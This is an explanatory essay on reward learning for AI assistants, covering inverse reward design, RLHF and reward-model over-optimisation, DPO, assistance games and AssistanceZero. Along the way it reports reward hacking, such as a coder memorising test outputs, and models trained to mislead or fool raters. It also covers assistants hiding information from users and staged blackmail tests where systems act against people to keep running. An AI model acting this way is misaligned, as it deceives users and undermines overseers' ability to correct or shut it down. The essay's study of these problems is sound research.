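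Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale. They would align a general-purpose assistant with standards for what a good assistant should do, negotiated by the people affected, rather than with the user's preferences. Most widely used systems work differently. A brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) cites their paper when it observes that developers still assume, openly or tacitly, that a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values.

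## Acting on a fixed reward or staying uncertain about it (2017 to 2026)

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants still has to act. Suppose it has two candidates for her reward function and thinks reward 1 is 80% likely to be right and reward 2 is 20%. Plan X is worth 8 under reward 1 and −20 under reward 2, while plan Y is worth 5 under both. The assistant can also ask her which reward is right, but asking subtracts 1 from the value of the plan it then chooses.

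| How the assistant handles its uncertainty | Plan it follows | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| It acts as if the likeliest reward were true | X | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4 |
| It acts on the mean of the two rewards | Y | 5 |
| It asks first | X under reward 1, Y under reward 2 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 6.4 |

Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting on the mean is best for an assistant that can't learn anything more. The assistant here can learn more by asking, so asking is better as long as she knows the answer and the question lowers the reward by less than 2.4. The usual way of training chatbots is closest to the top row, because it picks one reward function and optimises it. A smaller body of research has tried to build systems that fit the bottom row.

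### Treating a written reward as evidence

Uncertainty about the reward can be useful even when a designer has given the robot a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants, because she wrote it with particular situations in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalise it. When the shortest route later crosses lava, the robot drives into it.

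Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true reward, in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the set of weights she wrote and w\* is her true set. φ̃ is the average feature totals the robot would collect in the training environment if it followed w̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that she chooses among reward functions instead of actions. The robot combines this rule with a prior to get a posterior over w\*.

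Exact calculation is very slow because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function she could have written. One of the paper's approximations turns the problem back into IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and runs Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method on them.

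The training maps contain no lava, so the robot crosses none whatever weights Alice writes. The robot therefore can't learn how she feels about lava from her choice of weights, and its belief about this stays at the prior. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 for a square of lava equally likely. A route through one such square saves four steps, each of which lowers the reward by 1. If lava is worth 0, as Alice's function implies, the robot should take this route.

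The mean of the three weights is also 0, so a robot that acts on the mean drives into the lava too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst case. In that case, a weight of −10, the route through the lava earns 6 less reward than the detour, so the robot goes around.

If the robot's probabilities were right, this caution would lose 4 on average. It makes sense if the prior is too optimistic, for instance because unfamiliar terrain is more often dangerous than valuable. A robot whose prior reflected this could avoid lava by acting on the mean.

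Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it will move only when moving is better under every reward it considers possible. The method worked best when the robot compared routes with its average behaviour in the training environment.

The experiments used simulated designers and grid maps. The test maps were 5% lava, and a robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally.

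In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. The test map included squares that registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A literal robot could go to these squares if the written reward relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed, because the designer might have meant the reward to depend on either sensor.

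Robots usually don't have a ready-made feature for whatever their designers forgot, so in a harder version the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square. The designer fitted her reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava. All the methods did worse when a program first labelled each square as one of the three familiar terrains, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

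The same caution would make the robot drive around a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions would be key. Their method needs a prior that gives some probability to the true reward function or one close to it. The robot is never given the true reward function, although a follow-up paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the method as starting from "the true reward function and the proxy reward function".

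An agent can also have a reason to be careful without assuming the worst. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that has an imperfect written objective and will learn the true one later. It shows that the agent's best policy trades off reward from the written objective against the ability to achieve a range of future tasks. In the opening example, an assistant that will learn the true reward tomorrow expects 7.4 if it can keep both plans open until then, and 5 if it commits to plan Y today. Driving into lava would be a mistake for such an agent because a destroyed robot can't achieve any future tasks.

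### From human ratings to a fixed reward

Some early plans for AI alignment involved using IRL on a huge scale. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a post on LessWrong, describes a "very naive" version. Researchers would infer a reward function that represents human values from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

Chatbot developers instead collect judgements about the system's own answers. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has four steps:

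1. Train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers.
2. Have the model write several answers to each prompt, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to these preferences.
4. Train the language model to write answers with high scores, while keeping it close to the model from step 1.

Step 3 normally assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

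1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts that people choosing between the two will pick A 73% of the time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a single formalism for many kinds of evidence about a reward function, including demonstrations, comparisons, and people pushing a robot away or turning it off.

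Fitting the reward model therefore counts as IRL in the broad sense of inferring a reward from human choices, but not in Ng and Russell's narrower sense, because the raters only have to judge the answers and may be unable to write good ones themselves. The model also assumes that a single reward function explains all the raters' choices. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the model gives both answers the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

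Step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward model is a point estimate, and the training treats its scores as the truth.

### What happens when a system optimises the estimate too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

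One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its starting point by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data (this β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann rule). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve,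 R = d(α − β log d).

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and did not over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

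Random errors in the proxy can explain only part of this. Suppose each proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average would then have an expected true reward only 1 above average, because selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. But selecting for higher proxy scores would still raise the expected true reward, never lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the errors must take some other form, or that optimisation lowers the true reward in some other way.

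### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a system should go with a given number of human comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the average gain is at most

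σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula comes from a simple fact about random draws: the best of n lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve no more than 2M different answers, so they can't help the system do better than find the best of the relevant ones. Similarly, a divergence of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers.

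A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller K leaves some of the raters' information unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Collecting more data helps only slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

The experiments again used a reward model in place of people, this time one with 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score when the labels had no errors, and about 95 to 96% when noise had changed a third of them.

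For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the low returns. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had written. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work tests with human preferences and with further training of the language model.

A limit on divergence allows for errors in the reward model only crudely, because it restricts every change equally, whether or not the raters' judgements support it. Some researchers instead train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the scores may be wrong. Suppose four models score answer A at 10 and a fifth scores it at −5, while all five score answer B at 5. The average favours A (7 against 5), but a system that uses the lowest score chooses B, similar to how the cautious robot avoided the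 lava.

Aouad and colleagues cite several papers from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles or other pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble does not reveal an error that all its members share, for example because every rater preferred confident answers to correct ones. Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that a policy trained on the most likely reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, but the pessimistic policy succeeds only if the data cover the relevant options well enough. Pessimistic systems of this kind still do not seek human input on which score is right.

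### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the solution to step 4 of RLHF. If the training objective is the reward minus a penalty for divergence from the starting model π₀, the best policy for a prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

where y is an answer and β sets how weak the penalty is. Solving for the reward gives

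r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. A developer can therefore adjust the language model directly until the rewards implied by its probabilities predict the raters' choices. For example, if β = 1 and the model has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, the implied rewards predict that raters prefer A 80% of the time.

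This changes where the reward is stored but not who is assumed to know it. The method still assumes that raters choose as if they shared one reward function, and it still produces a point estimate. It can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the judge and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted results from methods of this kind well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

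For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can have a program check the answer instead of inferring a reward from human behaviour. They then know the reward function because they wrote the checks. But the checks may not cover everything they want. If a coding system learns to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, it gets full reward for a useless program. Inverse reward design would treat the tests as evidence of what the developers want in situations like the ones they tested.

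### Learning and acting together

All these methods estimate a reward first and then use it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argued that a system should do both at once, as in an assistance game, using a single policy to choose when to learn, when to act and what is worth learning. The paper also showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP, the kind of problem that Hadfield-Menell's imaginary coordinator faced.

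One advantage is that the assistant asks only useful questions. Suppose the assistant in the opening example is also unsure whether plan X is worth 8 or 12 under reward 1. A program designed only to estimate the reward accurately might ask about this, even though the answer would never change which plan is best. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for the idea of reducing uncertainty only where it affects a decision. Its assistant advises people and leaves the decisions to them, on the grounds that a system would have to know the reward function to decide for them.

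RLHF gives a chatbot much less reason than an assistance game does to ask what a person wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages clarifying questions. It also rewards fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving her.

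### AssistanceZero

Until 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the block-building video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the finished house, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Each action that brings the house closer to the plan earns 1 point, and each wrong action loses 1.

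They first trained the assistant with a simulated human using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned that placing blocks loses points before it learned to guess the plan. The best of several improved versions built 7% of the house.

One of these changes rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might get more reward by preventing the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

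AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires the result and reward of each move, but the assistant isn't told what the human will do next or what she wants. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the probability of each type of block at each location in the plan. The search uses these predictions to calculate the average reward of each move.

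The assistant thus acts on a mean reward, but not a fixed one. When the search simulates the human placing a block, it also updates the estimate of the plan, so it can account for what the assistant will learn later.

With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated human to compare it with assistants trained in two common ways. One, similar to GitHub Copilot's code completion, predicted the human's next action and took that action when its confidence was high. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant, as chatbots do before RLHF.

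| Assistant | Actions the simulated human needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high, for instance, a person could remove one or two of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest.

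The study is good evidence that assistance games can work with more than a handful of goals. It does not show that they work better than RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not test. RLHF raters would have had to compare single actions, such as a step left and a step up, and it is hard to say which is more helpful. The participants also had the plan in front of them, so the task satisfies the assumption that the human knows the reward. Someone still deciding what kind of house she wants would be harder to help.

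The assistant's performance depended heavily on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. Two of them, one approximately Boltzmann-rational, treated the player as simply trying to maximise the reward. These two predicted real players' actions poorly and led to the worst assistants. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

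It is also unclear how such an assistant represents its uncertainty. During training, AssistanceZero searches using explicit probabilities for each block, but the final network did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off. Without the search, actions come directly from a neural network trained to copy it. That network may still represent several possible plans internally, but good results in Minecraft do not prove this, and a network that learned shortcuts could fail with unfamiliar goals.

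Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots by the same method. θ would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The hidden tests would give the assistant an incentive to look for bugs the user would never notice. However, the judge would be given θ during training, so any mistake in the description or in how the judge reads it would remain.

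### When a helpful assistant hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that can affect what the human sees. Its first example favours assistance games over RLHF. An assistant tries to install software on a computer that doesn't record errors, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without an error record, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns on error recording first, she runs the experiment only when the software works, for an average of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas earlier research had shown that RLHF can reward hiding them.

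But an assistant that shares the human's reward can also have reasons to hide things from her. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with her observations if it gives her less information than another action with the same effects on the world and on the reward. They found three reasons an assistant might do this.

- **The assistant knows something it cannot say.** The human asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her computer. If five are available and two are compatible, a random choice from the full list works 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the incompatible ones, every choice works.
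- **The assistant wants to find out what she prefers.** She cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor and a little about who made its main processor. If the two computers on offer differ only in the maker, her choice reveals nothing important. By making one of them look as if it has a graphics processor, the assistant can learn her stronger preference and use it later.
- **She makes mistakes.** One of two settings for a program is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because the manual leads to more errors when the difference is small.

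Honest communication removes the first two reasons. Emmons and colleagues proved that if both sides can send each other any message without penalty, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even if the human takes what she sees at face value and picks what is best for her at the moment. They add that real messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

Whether hiding the incompatible versions counts as interference also depends on whether the human knows the assistant's policy. If she does, the shorter list tells her which versions are compatible, which the full list did not. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the human and the assistant both choose their policies optimally, the assistant never needs a policy that tells her less overall. This result does not help a human who doesn't know the policy or makes errors.

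In the experiments, the assistant had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information. Interfering also had a drawback, because hiding a product from the human destroyed information that only she had. A rule against hiding anything would make some helpful assistants less useful. But someone who discovers that her assistant showed her a false description of a computer can't easily tell whether it was trying to help.

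### Systems that imitate people

The 2016 paper on assistance games warned that a robot that adopts a human's reward as its own will want coffee for itself. Russell thinks developers have since created a similar problem without inferring any reward, by training systems to imitate people. According to Hindustan Times, he said in late 2026 that until about 2020 researchers had tried to build systems that choose actions likely to serve their own interests. The newer systems imitate the words of people who want to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse, win votes and gain power, and Russell thinks the systems will probably end up with the same objectives.

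A designer can't fix this as easily as the coffee problem, because imitation learning does not produce a separate reward function she could tell the system to maximise on people's behalf. If Russell is right, the system acts on aims that nobody wrote down or inferred, and developers can't inspect those aims as they could a reward model. In Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, he says that AI systems have their own objectives and that people do not understand how they work.

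The blackmail tests he cites show that some systems will act against people to keep running, at least in a staged situation. They do not show that the systems learned this from imitating people, because there are at least two other explanations. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, as the coffee-fetching robot did. Or the system may have continued a familiar kind of story, in which a threatened machine fights back, without having any lasting aim. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, since very different combinations of goals and planning can produce the same behaviour.

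Other harmful behaviour seems to come from the later stages of training. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. A finished chatbot has been trained by both imitation and feedback, so its behaviour alone doesn't show which one caused the harm.

AssistanceZero provides a little evidence against the idea that a model automatically picks up people's goals by imitating them. The models that only imitated people predicted their moves best, but the best of these models had completed only 71% of the house after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. When Laidlaw and colleagues combined imitation with planning for an explicit reward, the model completed 91%. These models learned from only 18 sessions, though, and a language model trained on much of the internet may learn far more about what people are trying to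 achieve.

Researchers could test Russell's explanation more directly by comparing the same model before and after feedback training, when switching it off would not interfere with any task. If the model resisted both before and after training, imitation would be a more likely cause. If it resisted only when it had a task to finish, the older explanation about fixed goals would fit better.
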